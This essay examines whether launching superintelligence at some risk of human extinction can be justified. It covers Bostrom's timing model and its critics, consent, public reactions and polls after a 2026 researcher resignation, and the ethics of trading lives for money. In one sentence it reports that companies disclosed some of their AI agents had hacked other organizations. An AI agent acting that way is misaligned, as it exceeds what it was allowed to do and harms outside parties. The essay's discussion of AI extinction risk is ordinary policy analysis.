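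A cruder method multiplies the risk by the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. For eight billion people this comes to $800 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year, so humanity could not pay that much to remove the risk. If the figure is treated as compensation instead, a technology that made everyone $100,000 richer could justify a 1% chance of killing them all, and one that made everyone $1 million richer could justify a 10% chance.

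These calculations apply the value of a statistical life to risks much larger than the small ones economists used to measure it. A 1% risk is already ten times the largest yearly reduction in risk that EPA rules typically bring. As a risk grows, people's wealth limits what they can pay to avoid it, but not what they may demand to accept it. The $10 million figure also reflects American incomes, and most of the people at risk are poorer.

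The risk of extinction differs from the risk of a fatal accident at work in kind as well as in size. A worker who accepts higher pay for a dangerous job can expect that if the job kills him, his family will survive and have the money. Wage data therefore cannot show how much he would demand to accept a risk that his children would die with him.

### The people the model leaves out

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He sets aside future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as infinite ethics and the moral status of digital minds. In his 2013 paper, however, he gave future people almost all the weight. He acknowledges that on such a view, very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

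An earlier model, from Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), helps explain why the two views lead to such different answers. In it, humanity weighs the risk of launching AI against other dangers that build up while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to take, and he worried that selfish actors should accept even more. Someone who cares only about himself has more to fear from delay than someone who cares about humanity as a whole, because in any given year he is far more likely to die than some other disaster is to destroy humanity.

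Most people probably care about both their own lives and future generations. One reader of Bostrom's paper modeled this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, even this modest concern would extend the best delay from 9 years to about 22 and halve the risk at launch, from 32% to 16%.

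Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity killed. Suppose someone could give 3% of people 1,400 years each by killing the other 97%, chosen at random. The simple model rates this no worse than a 97% chance of killing everyone. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer the massacre to the gamble, because 240 million survivors could have descendants, yet almost everyone would find the massacre monstrous.

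Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable could be highly misleading. This is a fair account of the mathematics, but two tables in the paper have "Acceptable AI-risk" in their headings. He also suggested that killing a random group of people might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the results were the same. Many people would accept that distinction in general, but it is less clear that a company is merely allowing something to happen when it launches a system it believes may kill everyone.

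Some readers named possibilities that the main calculation leaves out. Doctors might learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, in which case people would lose much less by waiting for it. Bostrom discusses this and shows that it lengthens the best delay, but he does not estimate how likely it is. A badly controlled superintelligence might also keep people alive in conditions worse than death, and the loss could then exceed the 40 years in the formula.

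The surgery analogy drew criticism because the paper states it without conditions. In February 2026 the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the abstract in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. The abstract begins with the analogy and mentions the person-affecting view only in the next sentence. Häggström said he was "infuriated" by what he saw as a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He complained that Bostrom could encourage people to rush ahead and then say that he had only worked out what one moral view implies.

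In reply to similar complaints, Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his own view all things considered. He thought it could be one part of a more plausible view, and so worth examining separately. Philosophers often work this way, and his papers about future generations were just as one-sided. But the critics are right about the wording, because a reader who sees the surgery analogy on its own cannot tell that it depends on leaving out everyone not yet born.

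### Whose consent

A surgeon needs the patient's agreement before operating. Häggström illustrates the lack of such agreement for AI with a taxi driver who reaches a canal as the bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström grants that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also kill eight billion people, and its developers, unlike the driver, have not asked them.

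Häggström does not think the medical rule of individual consent can simply apply to everyone on Earth. If each person had a veto, somebody would block almost every large project, including many that have made people richer and healthier, but without vetoes some people would bear a risk they had refused. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He later called for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but if 60% of eight billion people agreed, the other 3.2 billion would still bear the risk against their will.

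Bostrom answered the complaint about patients' preferences by saying that a patient normally makes the final decision and that an analysis can help inform it. Similarly, he said, one can work out the consequences of launching superintelligence without settling who ought to decide. He is right about the calculation, but he also expected that the actual decision would probably not come from the most legitimate process.

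An informed vote might not produce agreement on a date, either. In Bostrom's model, a voter with ten years left to live and a voter with 60 prefer launch dates about 15 years apart, even if they agree on every probability. Whichever date won, one of them would face more risk from AI or a longer wait than was in their own interest.

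## Public reactions to extinction probabilities stated by AI developers

In September 2026 a very large audience learned that some of the people building AI thought it might kill everyone, and pollsters questioned Americans about this several times in the following weeks. Nobody has held a vote on whether or when to launch superintelligence, and too much else was going on for the episode to count as an experiment, but it is the best evidence so far of how people react when an AI developer gives a probability of extinction.

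### The resignation and the number

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which developers train a model on huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached 100 million people within two days.

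Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to TheWrap, he added that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about a future superintelligence, which Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior people at AI companies tend to be more worried.

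With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of killing everyone comes to 800 million expected deaths, far more than any official limit on risk would allow. But Hubinger had stated only a probability, without calling the risk worth taking or naming a benefit that would justify it. Readers who saw a taboo trade-off in his post had to supply the benefit themselves. They could easily assume it was money, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to The Indian Express, some investors thought it could be worth $2 trillion.

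### Whom people blamed

Politicians of both parties treated the two researchers' warnings as credible testimony. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called Coxon's posts "highly concerning" on the television programme *The View*. He recalled asking Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, for the odds that AI would destroy humanity. Musk had answered 10–20%. Cruz told the story as something that had shocked him, but he did not criticize Musk. Senator Bernie Sanders saw the warnings as an admission of the danger by the industry. He and Representative Greg Casar were already promoting a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced models until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

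Hubinger is the most telling case because he stated the probability and kept working for a company building the technology. None of these politicians is reported to have attacked him for it.

They and others mostly blamed the companies, or Congress for leaving the companies alone. The singer Sheryl Crow urged people to demand that "our leaders put aside their greed". Dilip Sarangan, a technology analyst, asked when society had become a testing environment. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, gathered complaints about Congress from people such as the journalist Eric Michael Garcia, who was "aghast" that it had held almost no hearings on AI's dangers. The site presumably chose the stronger reactions, so its article is weak evidence of how common such reactions were.

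Some people distrusted those giving the warnings. President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction and was worried about losing to China. *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, reports that he also dismissed talk of AI getting out of control as a sick conspiracy. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport was angry at Anthropic partly for what it had said. He accused AI companies of building tools they described as weapons and bragging about them.

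Newport was reacting to a company with a product to sell, whereas Coxon had just given up his job. People may find a warning more believable, and less offensive, when the speaker gives something up to make it. Even so, in a poll for the news site Politico, about half of American respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look more powerful.

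This pattern of blame fits Tetlock's model, because Coxon had condemned the gamble, while the companies were taking it and Congress had done nothing to stop them. But people who were only frightened and wanted someone to remove the danger would probably have blamed the same targets, so the pattern does not show why people blamed them.

### What the polls asked

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll taken within a week of Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed two weeks later, and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* reports its sample size. Three earlier polls provide context. YouGov conducted one, Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports another done for Yahoo, and Jain (2026)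 presented the third for the magazine *The Argument* in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

| Poll | Sample in the United States | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
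| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

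The poll questions in the table differ too much to show a steady rise in fear. A person can be concerned about something she thinks is unlikely, and a technology can threaten human survival without ending it. Only one poll from 2025 or 2026 found that a minority expected or feared extinction. That poll asked whether extinction was likely, and it sampled registered voters.

Some respondents also seem to agree with almost any alarming suggestion. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 25% were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. AI came fifth of nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Before the pollsters mentioned any cause, only 43% were concerned about human extinction, fewer than were later concerned about AI alone. In the Yahoo poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought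 it likely that AI would become too intelligent for humans to control, so at least 24% must have said both. So when 17% of people call the destruction of humanity almost certain, few of them can mean it as a forecast in the way Hubinger meant his 10%.

Jain's results suggest that many people who expect extinction give it little thought. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. While 27% thought AI would probably end humanity, a quarter of all voters thought so but left AI out of their top two. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction gave AI priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else, though rounding makes these figures imprecise. Outrage is supposed to make people want to act, but hardly any of these voters did in June, three months before Coxon resigned.

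The September warnings may not have changed public opinion of AI much. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver told the Los Angeles Times (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026) that his main concern was losing his job, though he also thought of the film *Terminator*. Companies had also recently disclosed that some of their AI agents had hacked other organizations. People who told pollsters that AI companies worried them could have been thinking of any of these things.

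### Pausing, slowing and accepting some risk

In a Politico poll with two options, 48% said AI was already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue because of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. These polls do not show overwhelming support for a pause, whereas Sanders said a recent poll showed that Americans overwhelmingly wanted to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. A question about superintelligence alone might well produce a larger majority.

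The choice of options seems to have mattered more than the accompanying arguments. In 2023 YouGov randomly divided its sample and asked about a six-month pause in three ways. Support was 57% without any arguments, 61% with a warning from technology leaders, and 60% with both the warning and a reply from critics.

The Politico results also show that some people will openly accept a risk of extinction. Since 78% saw at least some risk of AI destroying humanity and 31% wanted development to continue, at least 9% of the sample must have held both views. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) that 43% of respondents in the same poll thought it acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries if that made AI safer. Another 37% were willing to accept risk to keep the country ahead, and at least 15% of the sample must have held this view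 while also seeing some risk of extinction.

However, people who fear a Chinese victory may see a national lead as a matter of American lives and freedom rather than an ordinary good like money, and so see the choice as a tragic trade-off. The question also did not specify how large the risk was or that it meant extinction, so some respondents could have been thinking of job losses or hacking.

A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, came closer to asking people to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. Majorities considered the benefits of expert-level and superhuman AI good reasons to develop it and the risks good reasons not to. This suggests people are willing to think about both, but the survey did not measure how much of one they would trade for the other. Nobody seems to have published a study asking what chance of extinction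 people would accept in return for AI's benefits. Häggström's guess that ordinary people would dismiss the question with an obscenity remains untested. None of these polls measured anger at AI developers either. Quinnipiac came closest by asking about trust, and 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Five explanations for the anger

There are at least five reasons someone might be angry at a company that keeps building a technology its own researchers think could kill everyone.

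| Explanation | The objection | What should reduce the anger most |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo trade-off | The company is exchanging human lives for money | Benefits that consist of saving lives |
| Excessive risk | A 10% chance of extinction is too high for the benefits on offer | A much lower probability, or much larger benefits |
| Lack of consent | The company is deciding for everybody else | Approval by the people at risk |
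| Distrust of profit | The people making the decision stand to get rich from it | A developer with nothing to gain |
| Inconsistency | The company does not act as if it believes its own warnings | A developer whose conduct matches its words |

The reactions in September contain some of each. Crow's remark about greed could express distrust of profit or disgust at a taboo trade-off. Coxon raised several objections. One concerns consent. In The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he calls Anthropic's reasoning a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should settle in a company's internal chat. He also thought such a gamble required much greater certainty that no safer path existed, so showing that there was none might have met part of his objection.

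The title and summary of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* combine at least three of the explanations. Taken literally, the title rules out any product believed to have any chance of causing extinction, whether one in ten or one in a billion, regardless of its benefits. It also appeals to consistency by starting from the makers' own beliefs. The summary then turns from extinction to why "ruthless private companies" should have such power over the future, a concern a reader could share even if she thought the risk of extinction was zero.

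The taboo explanation has the least direct support. When Ford's memo became public, critics could point to a price of $200,000 per life, but critics of AI developers in September 2026 had no such figure. People in these reports complained that a company was taking the risk, and hardly anyone complained that it had compared lives with money. They may have assumed the comparison without mentioning it, but the other four explanations fit what they said more closely.

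The charge of inconsistency attracted the most discussion. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed and then published a plan to keep building AI. Coxon had already addressed why people would build something they thought might kill them. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but believed they had to build it first because no one else would act responsibly.

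If they really believe that, their conduct may be consistent. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think there is a 10% chance of extinction if they build superintelligence first and a 15% chance if a less careful company does. By continuing, they would expect to save

(15% − 10%) × 8,000,000,000 = 400 million lives.

Given those beliefs, they face a tragic trade-off between two dangers. But every company can believe that its rivals are less careful, and if they all do, none will stop. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a similar argument against the bill to ban superintelligence, saying that China would not stop just because the United States did. Outsiders who doubt the 15% will see only a company taking a risk it admits to. According to Marks, the decision to continue came from a mixture of commercial incentives and belief in the race. Because both favored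 continuing, even insiders find it hard to know how much each contributes.

### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test most of these explanations with a story like the one about Robert and the hospital. Participants would read that a developer has decided to launch a powerful AI system, and the story would vary in four ways:

- The chance that the system kills everyone is 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000,000.
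- The benefit is either higher incomes or cures for fatal diseases.
- The people who benefit are either the company's owners and paying customers, or everyone in the world.
- The company either decides alone or launches after two-thirds of the world's adults have voted in favour.

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions. With 100 people reading each one, the experiment would need 2,400 participants. To find the effect of the vote, researchers would compare the 1,200 people who read about one with the 1,200 who did not. If ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.8, the standard error of that difference would be

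1.8 × √(1/1,200 + 1/1,200) ≈ 0.07.

A difference of 0.2 points would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance. Estimates for smaller groups, such as those who read about a vote and a 1-in-10 risk, would be less precise.

Participants should give separate ratings of how wrong the decision was, how angry they are at the developer, what they think of its character and how much they want to punish it. They should also rate an employee who publishes the probability and a government that allows the launch. This would show whether people avoid blaming the person who states the probability.

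The two benefits would have to be equally attractive, or people might prefer the cures just because they were more valuable. A separate group of participants could first say what increase in income they would value as much as the cures. If the main experiment used that amount and people were still much angrier about the money, that would be good evidence of a taboo. If the excessive-risk explanation is right, anger should fall steeply as the probability falls and hardly depend on the kind of benefit. If consent matters most, the vote should remove much of the anger even at 1 in 10. If distrust of profit explains the anger, it should depend heavily on who benefits, although some people would object to the unfairness without distrusting anybody. A version with a public laboratory instead of the company would help distinguish distrust of profit from objections to unfairness.

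The smallest probability would probably be the least informative. Many people in the wheat experiment treated 1 in 10,000,000 as almost zero, and researchers can't observe a reduction in anger if nobody is angry to begin with.

Comparing two hypothetical developers could show whether people object more to the taboo trade-off or to hypocrisy. Both believe there is a 10% chance that their AI will kill everyone, and both go ahead. One says openly that the benefits are worth the risk, while the other says that nobody should ever gamble with human lives. If the taboo explanation is right, people should be angrier at the first, who is consistent but has made the forbidden comparison aloud. If people mainly object to hypocrisy, they should be angrier at the second. A third developer could sincerely believe that the risk is zero while independent experts put it at 10%. If people judged him much more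 leniently, that would suggest they care whether a developer knew of the risk, like the jurors who said of General Motors that "they knew".

Researchers could also test whether the hospital experiment's most distinctive result holds for AI developers. They could ask people to judge two developers who refuse to launch an AI, one immediately and the other after thinking it over for a year. Neither has exposed anyone to risk or made a profit, so if people thought less of the slower one, that would be hard to explain without something like a taboo. But many people might admire the year of thought, particularly if the AI could have cured their own illness.

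A story about a vote cannot fully test consent, because the study's participants did not vote in it. Researchers could ask participants how they would have voted and separately analyze those who would have voted no. If these people were still less angry when a majority had approved the launch, the fair procedure would have mattered to them even though they opposed the outcome.

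## Whether the outrage is an error or a reason

Even if that experiment showed why people are angry at AI developers, it would not show whether the anger is justified. Some psychologists and legal scholars think that refusing to compare lives with money is a mistake, and that other people die because of it. Philosophers and game theorists have given several reasons for refusing, and these reasons do not all rule out the same thing.

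### Two programmes and one budget

Suppose a safety agency has $60 million a year for two programmes. Better road markings prevent one death for every $1 million, and filters at a chemical plant prevent one for every $10 million. Its officials think ranking lives by cost would be indecent, so they divide the money equally.

| | Deaths prevented on the roads | Deaths prevented near the plant | Total |
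|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million each | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| $60 million for road markings | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The equal division leads to 27 more deaths a year. The officials have made a trade-off anyway, since they let 30 more drivers die to protect three people near the plant. Because they never wrote the trade-off down, nobody can challenge it.

The example does not require a price on life. The budget is fixed and there are lives on both sides, so a person who thinks a life is worth infinitely more than money has as much reason as anyone to prefer saving 60 lives to saving 33. The officials would need a price only to decide whether the budget should be $60 million or $70 million.

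Real spending is uneven too. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) gathered published American estimates of what it costs to save a year of life. The 587 measures ranged from some that saved more money than they cost to others that cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

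Tengs and John Graham, a risk analyst at Harvard, then estimated how many years of life the same money could save if it were spent most effectively. According to a summary by the think tank NCPA, 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. The best use of that money would have saved about 1,230,000 years.

Such estimates depend on the figures behind them, and some of the figures in the summary look wrong. It lists seat belts on 3% of school buses as costing $1.6 million a year and saving one child annually, at a cost of $2.8 million per year of life. But a child who survives may live another 65 years, which would make the cost about $25,000 per year of life. Even if analysts gave much less weight to distant years, the cost would stay far below $2.8 million. An official who trusted the higher figure might cut a programme that was good value.

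Nobody could have redirected the $21.4 billion as a single budget, either. NCPA lists $2.8 million a year for controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants, which saves at most one life a decade. If the plants pay for this themselves and the government drops the rule, their owners will keep the money, and it will not fund heart transplants. People who live nearby will face a higher risk so that the owners can make more profit. The estimate shows how much a well-coordinated society could gain, but repealing an expensive rule would not necessarily save anyone.

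The gap is wider still between countries. *Save 4.2 million lives and generate $1.1 trillion in economic benefits* (2023) proposes 12 investments that would save that many lives a year for $41 billion, or just under $10,000 per life if the cost is also yearly. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that malaria nets avert the death of a young child for about $7,000. The US Department of Transportation will spend up to $14.2 million to prevent a death, roughly 2,000 times as much. If only the number of lives mattered, the department should buy nets instead of crash barriers. Most people wouldn't call its failure to do so an error, because they think a government owes something extra to its own residents. Anyone who agrees with them accepts that there can be good reasons not to spend money where it saves the most lives.

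### A rule of thumb outside its range

Sunstein's *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* recommends cost-benefit analysis as a remedy for predictable mistakes. People often judge one case at a time, react with intense emotion, and notice the benefits of a measure but overlook its costs. Sunstein later explained the outrage itself as a moral heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually works but that people also apply where its justification no longer holds.

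The rule that nobody should knowingly cause a death is excellent for someone mowing a lawn or playing a sport. But a government that builds a highway knows that some drivers will die on it, and hardly anyone thinks it should therefore build no highways. Sunstein suggests that people see anyone who acts knowing that deaths will follow as a cold-hearted monster, and that a written analysis makes that knowledge impossible to overlook.

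Sunstein illustrated this with two companies that each have ten million customers. Company A knows that its product will kill ten of its customers. Company B knows that its product carries a one-in-a-million risk of death for each customer. Either could remove the danger for $100 million. Sunstein predicted that people would punish Company A more severely, though he had collected no data. If the risks to Company B's customers are independent, the chance that none of them dies is only about 1 in 22,000, so the two companies have done practically the same thing.

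A study of airbags provides a clearer case of error. Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars at the same price. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying, while drivers of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the crash and a further 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag. More than two-thirds chose the first car, although people preferred a 1.01% risk to a 2% risk when no safety device caused the deaths. Sunstein thinks they were treating the airbag deaths as a betrayal and applying a rule against rewarding betrayal, which makes sense for babysitters and security guards. But choosing the first car nearly doubled their risk of dying in a serious accident, and its only advantage was avoiding the 0.01% risk from the airbag.

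It is harder to prove that people who condemn Ford or Robert are wrong, because that requires a moral standard to judge them by. Sunstein tries to use one that almost everybody shares, that consequences matter when other things are equal. The legal scholar Matthew Adler replied that this standard is too weak, because someone can accept it and still believe that a rule against knowingly killing outranks consequences. To show that she is mistaken, Sunstein has to claim that consequences sometimes override the rule, and she may reject that claim.

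Baron accepts the more controversial standard, that moral intuitions should be tested against utilitarianism, the theory that the best act or policy is the one that does the most good overall. He sees no need to wait until everyone agrees with that theory. To those who don't, he argues that if you want policies to have good consequences, you should set aside intuitions that make the consequences worse. His experiments give the error theory some support, since many people dropped an absolute rule after he made them think of exceptions. But most kept it, and they may have had reasons that his questions did not bring out.

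### What comparison can damage

Tetlock's group borrowed the idea of constitutive incommensurability from Raz, who also had a more general account of values that resist comparison. On his account, two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Imagine a student who can't rank a career in law against one in music. If the two were equally good, an extra £500 a year at the law firm would make law the better choice. If she still can't rank them with the extra £500, they were not equal. One could reply that she just doesn't know which is better, and that more experience would tell her.

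This kind of incommensurability gives nobody a reason for outrage, because the student can compare the careers without harming either. Raz's claim about marriage and friendship is different, because he thinks that refusing to put a price on a friend is part of being a friend. A man may take a well-paid job abroad that keeps him away from his wife for a year. If somebody offered him the same salary merely to stay away from her for a year, he would be insulted, because accepting would mean selling her company.

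The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has similarly argued that people should value different things in different ways, as well as to different degrees. A price suits a tool, which we properly use and replace when something better comes along, but not a person, whom we owe respect. The political philosopher Michael Sandel made a related argument about pollution permits. He said that a fine expresses the community's judgement that a company has done wrong, whereas a fee makes pollution one more business expense. Sunstein answered that nobody sells licences for assault because the right amount of assault is zero, but the right amount of pollution is above zero as long as people want electricity.

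Raz and Anderson's arguments do not justify the officials who divided their $60 million equally. The officials are not the drivers' spouses or friends, and preventing 60 deaths instead of 33 is a good way to respect people's lives. The arguments bear more on how officials should understand a price once they have one. The $14.2 million figure helps the Department of Transportation plan its spending, and an official who told a widow that it was what her husband had been worth would have misunderstood it. An economist also cannot refute Raz by pointing to scarce budgets, because someone who refuses to sell a friendship is not allocating a budget.

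Anderson also objected to Sunstein's view that reflection overrides intuition. She thinks deliberation has to start from what people already value, which they can then revise in light of the consequences. If she is right, outrage is evidence that the analysis may have left something out, and a good analyst would look for the omission before dismissing the complaint.

### What official prices leave out

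The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling list several such omissions. A worker with few other job offers may accept a dangerous job for very little extra pay, which lowers the official price of a life. His wage also doesn't reflect what his children would pay to keep him alive. Analysts then apply that price to people who never accepted the risk. They also tend to leave out benefits that nobody knows how to price, such as a river people can swim in.

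Future deaths also count for less, because analysts usually discount them. At 3% a year, a death in 100 years that would count as $10 million today counts as about $520,000. Popular opinion offers little guidance on whether this is right. Surveys by Maureen Cropper and colleagues suggested that people value saving one life now as much as saving 45 lives in 100 years, which implies a discount rate of about 3.9%. But when asked another way, most people thought that a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years were equally bad.

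Many of these complaints are reasons to improve the analysis rather than abandon it. Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, agree that agencies sometimes make the mistake of ignoring moral values. They would measure these values by how much individuals would pay to protect them. *In Favor of Clear Thinking* (2010), a reply to Bennis, Medin and Bartels's defence of moral rules, also argues for building those rules into cost-benefit analysis.

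This would work for a family's grief or a clean river, but less well for rights. If a woman has a right not to have poison in her well, it should not matter how much other people would pay to have that right respected. A majority who cared little about her would put a low price on it. Ackerman and Heinzerling were thinking of wrongs like this when they asked whether a company or agency that endangers people should be pardoned once it has spent $6.1 million per statistical life on safety.

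### When one person gains and another pays

Suppose a factory could save $30 million with a process that exposes each of its 10,000 neighbours to a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. At $10 million per statistical life, the expected harm is $10 million and the net gain is $20 million, whether or not the factory compensates the neighbours. They might all agree to the change if the factory paid each of them $1,000, but without payment they would be worse off.

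Economists often approve of a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if no compensation is paid. So the case for cost-benefit analysis does not formally depend on the same people bearing the costs and getting the benefits. But much of its appeal comes from cases like the airbag, where one person does both. Sunstein sets aside cases in which the rich gain and the poor pay, and grants that fairness can justify a different decision in those cases.

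The same difficulty arises in the two-programme example. Three people near the chemical plant would lose their protection so that 30 drivers could live. Officials could tell them that anyone with an equal chance of being a driver or a neighbour would have chosen the plan that saves 60. This is a good answer if everyone in the region drives and anyone might live near the plant, but a much weaker one if the neighbours are too poor to own cars.

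### Why people distrust those who look

*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives a reason to object to the calculation itself. It points out that people admire a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, but are suspicious of one who first asks how long it is. The second colleague may still help, but she has revealed that she would refuse if the paper were long enough.

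They describe this as a game between two players. In each round, one player receives an envelope containing the amount she would gain by cheating, which is usually small but sometimes large. She can look inside before deciding whether to cooperate. The other player sees whether she looked and whether she cooperated, then continues or ends the game.

A company that runs a plant beside a town, for example, might earn $1 million in a year when it operates safely. By cutting corners, it could earn $2 million in nine years out of ten and $50 million in the tenth. As long as the town lets it continue, the company has a 90% chance of operating for another year, so if it is always safe, it can expect to earn $1 million/(1 − 0.9) = $10 million in total.

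A company that looks in the envelope will cut corners when it finds $50 million there, because that is more than $10 million. Suppose instead that the town will close the plant as soon as it catches the company looking. The most the company can then expect from cheating is one year's average temptation:

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = $6.8 million.

This is less than $10 million, so it does better to stay safe and never look. In general, let *a* be the gain from a round of cooperation, *w* the chance of another round, *p* the probability of a small temptation, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the gains from cheating when the temptation is small or large. Not looking makes cooperation possible where it would otherwise break down if

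*pc*₁ + (1 − *p*)*c*₂ ≤ *a*/(1 − *w*) < *c*₂.

The town also needs a reason to look. Suppose it gains $1 million from each safe year and loses $20 million in each year the company cuts corners. If the company cheats only when the temptation is large, and that happens one year in ten, it costs the town an average of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = $1.1 million a year. The town is better off without that company, even if the company has behaved well so far.

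In simulations where players came to adopt whatever strategies did well, some populations settled on cooperating without looking. People could therefore come to feel that looking is wrong without working out why. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) showed that similar reasoning can apply when the players meet only once.

The theory fits how readers blamed Robert for thinking so long about the million dollars. Hoffman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet immediately than of someone who hesitated first. A wallet isn't sacred, so part of the reaction to Robert may be that people are generally suspicious of anyone who hesitates to do the right thing.

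Direct tests give the theory partial support. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, concluded that people use uncalculating cooperation to make others trust them. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, also found that helping without checking the personal cost was a sign of trustworthiness, but their evidence that observers trusted such helpers more was mixed.

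In the game, the town condemns the company for looking in the envelope even when it goes on to operate safely, but the envelope contains only the company's own gains. Hoffman and colleagues note that voters want politicians to consider fatalities carefully before invading a country, and object when politicians consider their own chances of re-election. A regulator who compares road markings with filters has nothing to gain from either, so she is not making the kind of calculation the town condemns. Ford was counting its own gains when it argued that a safer fuel system would cost too much. The protective argument therefore justifies suspicion of people who calculate what they would gain from endangering others, but not the same suspicion of everyone who compares lives with money. Onlookers may, however, find it hard to tell whose gains someone is counting.

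In *AI and Asbestos*, Bjarnason expresses this suspicion about the harms of AI in general. He is a web developer and finds it "patently offensive" when people in his industry accept harm to others because AI tools make their own work easier. He compares them to the asbestos industry, whose campaigners talked about cheaper car parts and treated the deaths as a small sacrifice. The comparison also shows why somebody has to estimate the deaths, since otherwise the public would have heard only about the car parts.

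Hoffman and colleagues call laws against taboo trade-offs socially suboptimal, because advocates gain other people's trust by supporting them while society is left worse off. Their example is the ban on euthanasia. This conclusion seems too sweeping. A town that forbids a company to trade its residents' safety for profit is protecting those residents as well as displaying its own virtue. Even the euthanasia ban has defenders who want to protect patients from relatives who would inherit.

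### When nobody could correct the mistake

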